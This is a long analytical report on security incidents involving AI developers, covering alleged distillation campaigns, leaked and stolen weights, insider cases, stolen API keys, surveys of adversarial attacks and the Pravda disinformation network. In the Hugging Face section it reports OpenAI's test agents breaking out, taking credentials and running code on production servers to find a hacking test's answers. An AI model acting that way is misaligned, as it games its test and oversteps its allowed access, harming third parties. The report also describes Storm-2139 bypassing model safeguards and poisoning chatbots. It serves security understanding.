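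Anthropic detected the campaign it attributes to MiniMax before MiniMax had released the model it was training, and later compared the timing with MiniMax's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model, the campaign's operators redirected nearly half their traffic to it within 24 hours. The speed of the switch alone doesn't identify MiniMax. A business with an ordinary product would rarely switch so fast, but a reseller whose customers all wanted the newest model might.

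Outsiders cannot tell whether to add together Anthropic's two sets of figures for Alibaba. In June Anthropic counted more than 25,000 accounts. In September it attributed over five times as many exchanges as in June to about a seventh as many accounts, for a period that overlapped the first by five weeks. It had grouped the September accounts by their shared instruction, so the two counts may describe different parts of the same activity.

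OpenAI was more cautious about who was responsible. It was not sure that all the operators belonged to one group, and did not say how many of the users had links to Moonshot. Tom's Hardware notes that the attempts were "not necessarily successful". Moonshot's Kimi K3 model came out on 16 July, eight days before the campaign's two-day peak, so answers collected during the peak cannot have helped train the released version.

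Better independent evidence comes from more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents that Reuters reviewed for The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals as chip curbs bite*. In a paper from April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material for smaller Qwen models. A university team had earlier used about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 to build 10,750 training examples for another Qwen model. These documents establish that Chinese developers train on American models' output and publish the results, but they do not confirm the fraudulent accounts or the far larger numbers.

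### Dates that do not fit

The advisory contains an error, or at least a badly worded claim, about its best-known case. The agencies say that DeepSeek used several American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Their list includes GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. Even Claude 3.7, the oldest Claude model on the list, came out after R1.

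DeepSeek later released updated versions of both models, and the agencies may have meant these too. That would explain why the list includes Claude 3.7, but not how DeepSeek could have used GPT-5 or Sonnet 4.5 by mid-2025. The dates don't disprove the accusation, because GPT-4 and GPT-4o are old enough to have contributed to the original R1, but most of the listed models are too recent to have done so.

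Moonshot's entry is also odd. It includes gpt-oss-20b, an open model whose licence lets anyone download it and use its output. The agencies also say that Moonshot used "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. But Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes only one distillation case involving Fable or the related Mythos models, and that case appears to be Zhipu's failed attempt. Both accounts can be true, because Anthropic published a selection of cases and the agencies may have other sources. The agencies do not explain how they know which models contributed to Kimi K3, so readers cannot check their claim.

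### How much of the rivals' ability distillation explains

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have caught up. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, calling it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Neither side estimated how much distillation contributed.

The text that Alibaba allegedly copied would be a small addition to pretraining but a very large supply for post-training, the later stage in which a model learns to reason and carry out tasks. If each of the 151 million alleged exchanges produced 1,000 tokens, the total would be 151 billion. Alibaba says it pretrained Qwen3, an earlier model family, on about 36 trillion tokens, roughly 240 times as many. Zhang and colleagues used only 10,000 answers in their experiments.

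CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that copied examples can help a model more than their number suggests. In reinforcement learning, a model that solves only 2 of 100 hard problems has little to learn from. If copied reasoning raises that to 20, it has ten times as many successes to learn from and can then improve without the model it copied. Kratsios is more sceptical and argues that the abilities of distilled models may not last, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

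The agencies call DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data, but that data is cheap. At the price Exame gives for Fable, $50 per million output tokens, a billion tokens cost $50,000, so several billion would hardly change DeepSeek's total. The larger omission is what American developers paid to build the teacher model. If DeepSeek did rely on their models, its low cost is little guide to what it would take to train a similar model without them.

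A slowdown in Chinese releases after American companies tightened their defences would help show how much Chinese developers rely on distillation. Zhipu's GLM-5.5 model, expected in November, is late. But on 19 November a US rule restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in overseas data centres, according to Lin, in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*, so the delay has at least two possible causes. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects less distillation to slow post-training and less computing power to slow the pretraining of new flagship models.

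Anthropic is also concerned that a copy is unlikely to keep the original model's safeguards against uses such as developing biological weapons. If the copy's developer releases its weights, nobody can withdraw them.

### The replies

China's embassy called the White House's April accusation "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. In private talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments. Chinese developers have since asked their regulator what separates ordinary use of foreign models from organised collection.

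Moonshot denied in July that Kimi K3 was produced by distillation, and has credited the model's improvements to changes in its architecture. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the time that it was "too early" to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models. Alibaba did not immediately respond to the September accusation, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). Moonshot could have both improved the architecture and trained the model on copied data.

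Critics also object that American developers built their models on other people's books, articles and pictures without asking. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. American companies have copied one another too. Elon Musk admitted in court that his company xAI had used OpenAI's output to train its models, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*.

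The objection weakens the American companies' moral claim more than their factual one, because it does not answer the charges about false accounts and stolen cards. The authors' lawsuit is a useful comparison because the ruling depended on how the company obtained the material as well as what it did with it. The judge held that training on lawfully bought books was fair use, but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not.

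### Theft or breach of contract

Distillation is not in itself illegal. OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's forbid this use without permission. If a customer breaks these terms, the provider can close the account or sue for breach of contract. But the customer may be a reseller, for example in Singapore, and a developer that bought transcripts from the reseller may never have agreed to the provider's terms.

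Copyright offers the providers little help, because US law protects works by human authors and a chatbot's answers usually have no human author. A trade-secret claim looks more promising for hidden reasoning. US law lets a company study a product to find out how it works, but not obtain a secret by misrepresentation. Providers sell ordinary answers to anyone who pays, but hide the reasoning. A developer that uses trickery to extract the hidden reasoning is therefore easier to accuse of theft than one that saves the visible answers. Using a stolen credit card or API key can be a crime regardless of what the developer does with the answers.

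US officials make a similar distinction. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote in July that sanctions would be "on the table" for covert, industrial-scale distillation that amounted to intellectual-property theft. He also threatened to put offenders on the Entity List, which restricts foreign companies' access to American technology. A Reuters report on 17 November mentioned the threat again but no resulting sanctions, listings or lawsuits.

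The chip rule that took effect two days later restricts computing power whether or not a company has distilled anything, so it may affect the accused companies sooner than any penalty for distillation. Operators of some overseas data centres that already serve Chinese companies must get permission by 17 February 2027 to continue. Anthropic, which has long supported export controls, argues that such limits also hinder distillation because using copied answers at scale requires advanced chips.

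## Recorded break-ins, leaks and insider thefts

Distillation copies a model's abilities without taking its weights. In other cases, the weights themselves or secrets about how they were made have been leaked or stolen. The public record of these cases is short, and most of it comes from the victims.

### Leaked weights

NovelAI, which sells an AI service for writing stories and drawing pictures, launched its picture models on 3 October 2022, and they were stolen three days later. An intruder got into the company's account on GitHub, a site where programmers store code, and other repositories. The models and source code then appeared on file-sharing networks. NovelAI soon announced the breach but could not get the files back. The models were tuned versions of Stable Diffusion, an open image model, and ran on a gaming graphics card, so people who downloaded them could use a paid product for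 free.

Meta's LLaMA leaked without a break-in. In February 2023 Meta announced this family of language models, with up to 65 billion parameters, and sent the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later somebody posted a link to the whole set on the message board 4chan. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but too many people already had the files for this to contain the leak. In Meta's own tests, the largest LLaMA was competitive with the best models other laboratories had described in print, which makes this the leak closest to the frontier of its time.

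A model from the French company Mistral was leaked in a similar way. In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a language model called "miqu" to Hugging Face, and people who tried it noticed that its answers resembled those of Mistral's own models. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed within days that an employee of an early customer had leaked an older model. The file stored each parameter less precisely than the original, the same shortcut that RAND expects thieves to use. Mensch said it also carried a watermark.

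In both leaks, people outside the company already had the file, so better security on Meta's or Mistral's own servers would not have prevented them. Each company's main protection was the recipient's promise not to share the file.

### Insiders

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and worked on the software for its AI data centres. Prosecutors said he uploaded confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023. He first copied the material into the Notes app on his Apple computer and turned the notes into PDFs, which hid the files' origin, according to ABC News' *Chinese national arrested after allegedly stealing AI trade secrets from Google*. Prosecutors put the number of files at more than 500 in the first indictment and more than 1,000 in a later one.

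The files Ding took described Google's own AI chips, its networking cards and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer, according to The Indian Express' *Ex-Google engineer convicted in US for stealing AI secrets for Chinese company* (2026). They included no model weights. While still at Google, he founded a company in China that told investors it only had to "replicate and upgrade" Google's platform. That would have been harder than it sounds, because chip designs are of little use without a factory that can make the chips.

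In December 2023, about 18 months after Ding's first upload, Google questioned him following an alert about some of his uploads. He told the investigator that he had uploaded the files to keep a record of his work and had no plans to leave, then booked a one-way ticket to Beijing and resigned. Google soon learned that he had presented his company at an investor conference, and the FBI searched his house and his cloud account.

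In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires an intent to benefit a foreign government. An FBI official called it the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage. On 20 August, however, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts (Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The judge found too little evidence that Ding, at the time of the thefts, knew or intended that they would help the Chinese government (Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*). Ding applied to a Chinese state talent programme in late 2023, months after the uploads in the indictment.

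On 1 September Judge Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. Ding's lawyers had asked for three months of home confinement. The standard range was zero to six months, which the judge considered too lenient for a "systematic, brazen" theft. In October the State Department sanctioned Ding's business network, which included five Chinese entities according to Hess (2026), in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

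A second insider case is still only an accusation. On 30 September 2026 OpenAI found a thumb-sized recorder, wrapped in toilet paper, in a USB port behind the television in an executive conference room. The FBI charged Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer, with planting it about two days earlier (The Straits Times' *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI engineer over covert recording device, DOJ says*). The room had no camera, so OpenAI installed one, which filmed Alfozan checking behind the television, according to the complaint.

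OpenAI saw no sign that the employee accused of bugging its conference room had taken model weights, source code or customer data, but a recorder in that room could have picked up plans and methods. The complaint does not explain what he meant to do with any recordings, according to The Times of Israel's *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging company conference room* (2026).

### Stolen keys and borrowed access

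Thieves who only want to use a model can do so with a customer's API key and do not need the model's weights. Google's security teams responded to several cases of this, known as LLMjacking, in 2026 and saw fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day. Greig (2026) reports in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that some victims' bills reached $1 million before anyone cut off the access. Some groups now specialise in breaking in and others in reselling the access.

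This trade could also supply people who train their own models on another model's answers (distillation). At Fable's price of $50 per million output tokens, $100,000 buys 2 million answers of 1,000 tokens each, 200 times as many as Zhang and colleagues used.

The best-documented group of resellers is one that Microsoft calls Storm-2139. Its members collected API keys that customers of Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service had left publicly exposed. They built software that used the keys and bypassed the service's safeguards, then sold access to people who made sexual images of celebrities, among other things. Microsoft noticed the stolen keys in July 2024 and sued that December. A court let it seize a website the group relied on, and in February 2025 Microsoft named four members, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. The group used the models without ever obtaining their weights.

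There is less evidence for an incident in April 2026 involving Claude Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities that Anthropic was offering only to selected organisations at the time. Bloomberg reported that a small group had used the model without permission through a contractor's access. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems. The access Bloomberg described would have let the group send prompts to Mythos but not copy it.

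### OpenAI's internal forum

Early in 2023 a hacker got into an online forum where OpenAI's employees discussed their latest work, and took details about the design of the company's technology. He did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. Managers told the staff and the board that April. They did not tell the public, because no customer data was involved. They also did not tell the FBI, because they thought the hacker was a private individual without ties to a foreign government. The New York Times revealed the break-in in July 2024.

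The stolen discussions fall into a category that RAND now calls algorithmic insights. A candid conversation about which training methods work might be more useful to a competitor than the weights of a model that will be out of date in a year.

### Hugging Face

On 9 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, the model library and hosting company. They spent four and a half days looking for the answers to a hacking test.

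The agents got into Hugging Face through the software that processes the datasets users upload. They used a file format that lets a dataset take its contents from another file, and pointed it at files on Hugging Face's own machine. The software returned those files, which included passwords and access tokens. A second flaw let the agents run commands on the server by putting them in a dataset's settings. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's account of both flaws.

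From there the agents collected more credentials and moved into several internal clusters. One shared credential gave full administrator rights, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026) reports that the agents ran code on 41 production servers. The only customer content they opened was five datasets that seemed to relate to the test. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models and checked that its software packages were clean.

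The loss was small more because of what the agents wanted than because of the host's defences. Someone who wanted to steal customers' private models, or plant backdoors in popular ones, would have started with the same access. Wiz had shown in 2024 that Hugging Face ran code hidden in uploaded model files and that credentials on its machines gave access further into its systems. The agents took much the same route two years later, using datasets instead of model files.

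Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself early in the week of 13 July, using a language model that sorts its security alerts. By then the agents had spent a weekend moving between clusters. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) lists a repair that makes serious alerts reach staff within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend alerts had not reached staff that quickly.

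The investigators tried to use commercial AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions, but the models' safeguards blocked requests full of real attack code. They switched to an open Chinese model on their own machines, which also meant that none of the stolen credentials in the logs went to another company.

When Hugging Face published its first account on 16 July, it did not know whose agents had attacked it. OpenAI apparently did not know either. Its employees began to see signs of the escape over the following weekend, according to Forlini (2026) in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. OpenAI came forward on 21 July. If it had not, the attacker might still be publicly unknown.

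### Fireworks AI

Fireworks AI runs open models for more than 10,000 business customers. On 6 October 2026 it discovered that criminals had used an employee's credentials to enter its network. They took billing records and secrets such as access keys. They also accessed some customers' datasets and partly built models, according to UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report.

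The second breach began on 23 October, when criminals attacked a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research machines. A day later they got into those machines through the provider and ran their own program. Fireworks noticed the same day, but the intruders had already reached more customer data.

Cybernews' *Uber confirms data breach exposing thousands of drivers’ personal information* reports that Fireworks' notice lists some customers' model weights among the compromised data. This is the clearest public case of criminals accessing weights on a commercial AI cloud. Since Fireworks specialises in open models, most of these were probably versions that customers had fine-tuned from models anyone can download. The thief would get the fine-tuning, and perhaps traces of the private data used for it, but not a frontier model.

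The damage spread to companies whose own systems had not been breached. Uber is notifying almost 150,000 drivers that somebody stole their personal data, including licence numbers. Cursor, a code editor company, had given Fireworks an access key. The attacker obtained this key, found further credentials in the exposed information, and used those credentials to publish a malicious extension (Inc. Russia). Cursor blocked the last of this activity on 1 November.

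### Anthropic's business software

A smaller breach at a supplier had affected OpenAI a year earlier. In November 2025 an intruder at Mixpanel, an analytics company OpenAI used, took the names, email addresses and approximate locations of some API customers (ITPro's *OpenAI hailed for ‘swift move’ in terminating Mixpanel ties*).

In October 2026 Cathedral, a security start-up, tested the defences of Anthropic, which pays outsiders who find flaws in its systems. Cathedral's researchers tried to break into Anthropic's software directly for several days and failed. They then set AI agents to work on the sales and administrative programs that Anthropic buys from other companies, and the agents found a way in within 12 hours. Cathedral reported that it could read meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages, some of them about Anthropic's most advanced models.

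Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral's testers had accessed a "limited set" of sales, personnel and IT systems. It said they did not reach source code, weights or customers' conversations with Claude, according to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*. Anthropic's monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral's report, and the company found no sign that anyone else had used the flaws. It also accused Cathedral of exaggerating the danger to national security and not disclosing everything it had done.

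Both sides have commercial interests. Cathedral offers cybersecurity to the US government, and a frightening report is good advertising. But in both accounts, a company only a few months old got inside. Alex Stamos, a security chief at another AI company, reviewed the findings for The Washington Post. He called them serious and thought Anthropic could have managed its suppliers much better.

OpenAI had a comparable test in July, when three researchers from Hacktron started with a malicious image on its public developer forum and reached its internal code repository in under 72 hours. They spent less than $3,000 on AI services, according to Infobae's *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026). The researchers did not report reaching model weights in either test. Infobae explains that an AI developer is like two companies, a guarded one that builds the models and an ordinary one that pays salaries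 and schedules meetings, but employees of the first discuss their work on the second's chat service.

### The stolen key to the government's mail

A much larger break-in, in 2023, exposed a weakness in the kind of cloud that hosts AI, though it did not involve AI itself. When someone logs in to a cloud service, the service issues a token, a short signed record of who the person is. Other machines check the signature instead of asking for the password again. Anyone who holds the signing key can therefore create a token for any user.

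Hackers whom Microsoft linked to China had one of these keys. It was meant for private email accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's software made it work for organisations' accounts too. From May 2023 the hackers used it to read the mail of more than 500 people at 22 organisations, including the US commerce secretary and the ambassador to China. They took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

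The State Department discovered the intrusion in June, about a month after it began, and told Microsoft. It could detect the intrusion because it paid for a more detailed log than most customers had and had written its own alert for unusual mailbox access.

The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel of officials and outside experts, reported in April 2024 that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture needed an overhaul. The key dated from 2016, and Microsoft should have retired it in 2021, but it changed these keys by hand and had stopped doing so after the procedure caused an outage. The Board found that other large providers had safeguards that Microsoft lacked, such as changing keys automatically. Microsoft never established how the hackers got the key. It published a likely explanation in September 2023 and left it uncorrected for months after beginning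 to doubt it.

The hackers read mail, and nothing in the findings suggests that they could have opened a customer's AI models with this key. The case matters here because access to hosted models also depends on credentials that the provider issues. A customer can do little about a forged credential except look for odd activity in its own logs.

### The cases compared

| Case | Way in | What the attacker got | Attacker | Time to discovery |
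|---|---|---|---|---|
| NovelAI, 2022 | Code repositories | **Weights** and source code | Unknown | About a day |
| LLaMA, 2023 | Someone with a copy | **Weights** | Unknown | Days |
| Mistral, 2024 | A customer's employee | **Weights** of an older model | Insider at a customer | Days |
| Google, 2022–23 | Employee's own access | Chip and system designs | Linwei Ding | About 18 months |
| OpenAI recorder, 2026 | Device in a meeting room | Nothing known | An employee, allegedly | About 2 days |
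| Storm-2139, 2024 | Exposed API keys | Use of models | Resellers in several countries | Not public |
| Claude Mythos, 2026 | A contractor's access, reportedly | Use of the model | Small group | Not public |
| OpenAI forum, 2023 | Internal forum | Design discussions | Private individual, OpenAI believed | Not public |
| Exchange Online, 2023 | Stolen signing key | Officials' mail | Group linked to China | About a month |
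| Hugging Face, 2026 | Uploaded datasets | Credentials, five datasets | OpenAI's agents | About 4 days |
| Fireworks, 6 October 2026 | Employee's credentials | Secrets, billing data, some partly built models | Criminals | Not public |
| Fireworks, 24 October 2026 | Cloud supplier | Customer data, **weights** among it by some reports | Criminals | Same day |
| Anthropic test, 2026 | Suppliers' software | Business data, Slack messages | Outside security start-up | Partly noticed before the report |

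The published accounts of the two Fireworks breaches agree that the intruders reached model files but differ on which breach exposed finished weights.

### How much of this was specific to AI

The attackers in the table got in through stolen credentials, flaws in ordinary software and access that somebody had given them. None needed model extraction, an adversarial example or poisoned training data to do so. The Hugging Face case comes closest to an exception, because only a company that processes other people's datasets can be attacked that way, but making a server run commands hidden in a settings file is an old way to attack websites. The SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* concludes that the operator's speed and autonomy were new but its techniques were not. Storm-2139 did need a technique specific to AI, but only after gaining access, to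 get around the safeguards on what the models would produce.

AI made some of the attacks cheaper, then, without changing the route. Cathedral's people failed for days where its agents succeeded in hours.

This supports the view that protecting AI systems from theft is mostly ordinary cloud security. The support is weaker than it appears from the table, which leaves out the alleged distillation campaigns, and those depend on how models learn. Attacks that leave evidence of a break-in are also over-represented in the record. A company can find a stranger's login in its records, but extraction looks like ordinary customer traffic, and a poisoned web page is outside the victim's network until the victim downloads it.

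### Whether a state has stolen frontier weights

No government or developer has publicly confirmed that a state stole the weights of a frontier model. LLaMA was near the frontier when it leaked, and any state could have downloaded it, but no state is known to have caused the leak. The Exchange Online hackers are the only attackers in the table whom investigators have tied to a government, and they stole email rather than model weights.

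The absence of a confirmed case is not very reassuring, because there are good reasons to think model thefts do not usually become public. Copying a model leaves the original in place, so discovery depends on someone reading the logs. Google took 18 months to notice theft by an engineer who had no known help from an intelligence service. OpenAI kept its 2023 break-in private for over a year, and the public learned of it from journalists. A state that had stolen a model would have strong reasons to keep quiet, and the victim's government might also keep quiet to avoid revealing how it found out.

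Some invented numbers make the point clearer. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 30 percent chance that at least one such theft has happened, and that a theft would have a 10 percent chance of becoming public. After hearing of none, the observer should lower the estimate to

(0.3 × 0.9) ÷ (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7) ≈ 0.28, or 28 percent

If nine in ten thefts became public, the same lack of reports would lower the probability to about 4 percent. Its value as evidence therefore depends almost entirely on how often victims notice thefts and disclose them, which nobody outside the intelligence agencies can measure. The Cyber Safety Review Board might have helped, since it could examine a serious incident and publish details the company had not disclosed, but the Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members in January 2025.

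Companies' statements after a break-in also need careful reading. OpenAI had "no indications" that Alfozan took weights, but that does not prove he took none.

The alleged distillation campaigns are a small piece of evidence that Claude's weights have not been stolen. The accused companies probably did not have the weights, since a company that did would have little need for thousands of false accounts to collect Claude's answers. The campaigns are weaker evidence about an intelligence agency, which might keep a stolen model for its own use and never pass it to a company.

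## Surveys and field reports of data manipulation and spoofing

Altered training data and misleading inputs leave fewer traces than a break-in. Evidence on how often attackers use them outside laboratories comes mainly from surveys, a few well-known cases and public incident databases.

### What practitioners have seen

Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), 18 of them with more than 1,000 employees. All the researchers worked at Microsoft, which sells machine-learning services. At each organisation they asked a developer who built models and the person in charge of security which single attack would do the most harm. Ten organisations chose poisoning and two chose adversarial examples. None chose physical-world adversarial examples, perhaps because none made cars or drones.

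Of the 25 organisations that gave a usable answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools to secure their models. Their security engineers mostly could not detect attacks on a model, which suggests that many of these organisations would have missed one. The interviews recorded fears and preparations, so they do not show how often attacks happened.

In *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues asked 139 practitioners whether anyone had ever circumvented their AI systems. The researchers worked mostly at universities and research institutes, did not pay the participants and kept the answers anonymous. Twenty-four people (17.3 percent) said yes, but only five described an attack on a model. Nine gave no usable details, six described data breaches, and four described ordinary attacks, such as criminals using a company's machines to mine cryptocurrency.

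Three of the five cases involved misleading inputs. Two of these were image-recognition errors in self-driving vehicles, which the respondents doubted were deliberate. In the third, job seekers spammed a system to improve their chances. The other two cases involved poisoning. One was described only vaguely. In the other, workers at a partner company who labelled training data felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the work. This case is similar to that of the labeller in the air force example, but the motive did not involve a foreign enemy.

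Excluding the two doubtful vehicle cases, three of 139 participants, or about 2 percent, had encountered such an attack. The researchers found these volunteers largely through online communities, so this is not a rate for the whole industry. Some participants may also have encountered an attack without recognising it, since only 28.7 percent claimed to know about attacks on machine learning. One participant's model got worse after a badly configured filter caused a single family of malware to dominate its training data, which looked like poisoning.

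Grosse and colleagues also asked about an attack they had made up, in which a pattern in the training data deletes the model. Participants rated it well below the real attacks, but some still reported high concern. Practitioners' fears are therefore weaker evidence than the incidents they describe.

### Breach statistics

IBM's yearly study of data breaches first covered AI security in 2025, when 13 percent of organisations reported a breach of an AI model or application (IBM, 2025). The share rose to more than 20 percent in the 2026 study (IBM, 2026), or 21 percent according to the law firm Alston & Bird. The Ponemon Institute conducted the 2026 study, and IBM sponsored and analysed it. IBM has a commercial interest in the result because it sells cloud, AI and security services.

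All 602 organisations in the 2026 study had suffered a breach of some kind between March 2025 and February 2026. The 21 percent whose breach involved AI, about 126 organisations, is therefore a share of breach victims. If, hypothetically, one in ten organisations had a breach that year, about 2 percent of all organisations would have had one that involved AI.

Most of those breaches were probably neither data manipulation nor spoofing. The two most common causes, at 27 percent each, were compromised APIs, applications or plug-ins and misconfigured cloud services. Alston & Bird lists prompt injection among the costliest types, so some respondents had apparently experienced spoofing, but the cost per case does not show how common it was. IBM's most prominent finding, that one in four malicious breaches was "AI-enabled", covers attacks in which criminals used AI, mostly for deepfake impersonation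 and malware, rather than attacks on AI systems.

The rise from 13 to 21 percent may partly reflect better detection. Digital Watch's *AI breaches push data leak costs to new heights despite global decline* reports that another 8 percent of organisations in the 2025 study did not know whether anyone had compromised their AI. If all of them had had a breach, the true share would already have been 21 percent. Companies also use more AI than they did, which gives attackers more targets.

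### Whether real attackers need the mathematics

At a research seminar in 2022, people from industry remarked that "real attackers guess". Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) built on this remark in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, arguing on economic grounds that an attacker with several ways to reach a goal will choose the cheapest, which is seldom a mathematical attack on the model.

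In a 2021 contest, teams had to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winners needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied on their knowledge of phishing. Ilyas and colleagues' attacks on an image classifier took many thousands of queries, though the tasks are very different. The third-placed team was the first to submit its solution, and the winners were the last. Most research measures attacks by counting queries, which leaves out the time an attacker spends.

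Commercial systems also surround the model with other defences. In Facebook's spam detection, the first layers block bulk attempts, including repeated test queries, and few messages reach the deep-learning model at the bottom. The system doesn't respond instantly, so a spammer has trouble learning which change to a message affected the result.

Apruzzese and colleagues examined phishing pages from a security company's working detector to see what real attackers do. In July 2022 alone, the detector could not confidently classify some 9,000 of them. The vast majority were unlike anything in its training data. The researchers looked closely at a small part of the remainder and found tricks that had been known for decades.

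This sample would miss any phishing page that the detector confidently judged harmless, because the company supplied pages about which the detector was uncertain. A well-made adversarial example can make a model confident in the wrong answer, as Goodfellow and colleagues' altered digits did. Apruzzese and colleagues concede that they cannot yet prove their claim.

The main reply is that an ordinary security team would not recognise the traces of such attacks. An image crafted to mislead a model arrives as a valid request, gets a valid response and is logged like any other. A poisoned model triggers no alert when it applies a false rule. Siva Kumar and colleagues describe machine-learning systems as "illegible" to security analysts, who cannot see how the systems work.

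The lack of known cases is better evidence about phishing filters than about military image recognition. Victims of phishing and spam complain, so a company eventually learns that something got through, even if it does not know how, whereas nobody complains when an image service overlooks a camouflaged launcher.

The claim about gradients also does not rule out other adversarial attacks. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that an attacker could create an adversarial example without calculating any gradient, by making random changes to a file and keeping whichever work best. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade software that detects network intrusions. This is plausible because outsiders cannot see inside such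 software or freely query it. But spammers and phishers routinely deceive models by simpler means.

### The Pravda network

A Russian network of websites called Pravda published 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025). It is disputed whether the articles changed what chatbots tell people.

NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, asked 10 leading chatbots about false claims spread by a Moscow-based network. *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) reported that the chatbots repeated the claims 33 percent of the time, and concluded that the network was deliberately trying to influence them.

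A second audit, in the peer-reviewed *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found much less. On 22 April 2025 researchers put 13 prompts to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2, four times each in Britain and Switzerland, which gave 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5 percent) supported a false claim, and 14 of those came from Gemini. Thirty-four answers (8 percent) cited Pravda sites, but only four used them to support a false claim.

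The second team criticised NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts, for using obscure questions designed to get past safety filters, and for counting some answers as bad even though they had flagged a claim as disinformation. Three of the team's own 13 prompts were easier, because they concerned broad claims that reputable media had already debunked. This explains little of the gap, since even if all 21 bad answers came from the other ten prompts, the rate would be under 7 percent (21 out of 320). Differences in counting rules and choice of chatbots probably explain more of it. The 5 percent figure is also less precise than a sample of 416 answers would suggest, because the answers cover only 13 prompts.

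The second team attributes the problem to "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published little. The team expected successful manipulation to show up across all kinds of questions, but all the citations of Pravda sites that it breaks down by prompt came from narrow ones. That inference is doubtful, because a manipulator would do well to flood subjects that nobody else covers, and the researchers acknowledge that people may create some voids on purpose. The results are good evidence that the network's influence was small in the spring of 2025, but not that it was accidental.

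Neither rate measures how often ordinary users encounter these claims, because both teams chose questions to elicit them. It is also unclear how much of the effect came from training. A chatbot that cites a Pravda page probably found it through a web search, which would make the case more like planting false reference documents than poisoning a model.

### Tyres on bombers

In the autumn of 2023 Russia began laying car tyres on bombers at its Engels-2 air base, which Ukrainian drones had repeatedly attacked. By October 2024 some Tu-95 bombers at Olenya, a base inside the Arctic Circle, had up to 20 tyres on each wing, according to DroneXL (2024). Some observers thought the tyres were meant to absorb blasts. Others suspected they were meant to confuse missiles such as Storm Shadow, which compare an infrared image of the target with stored pictures.

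In September 2024, Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, supported the second explanation, saying that with tyres on the wings, many computer-vision models "have difficulty identifying that that's a plane". The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* presents her statement as confirmation of Russia's purpose.

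Her statement is weaker evidence of the tyres' effect. She was describing models that detect aircraft in overhead images, not a particular missile's infrared seeker, and she cited no test results or missed strikes. The effect is plausible, given the earlier experiment with printed patterns on parked cars, but no public evidence links the tyres to a weapon that failed to find its target.

Moore was mainly concerned about how quickly users could respond. If they need six months to retrain a model to recognise aircraft with tyres, the enemy can put something else on the wings the next day. The tyres also fit the argument of Apruzzese and colleagues, because laying them on a wing requires no knowledge of the model.

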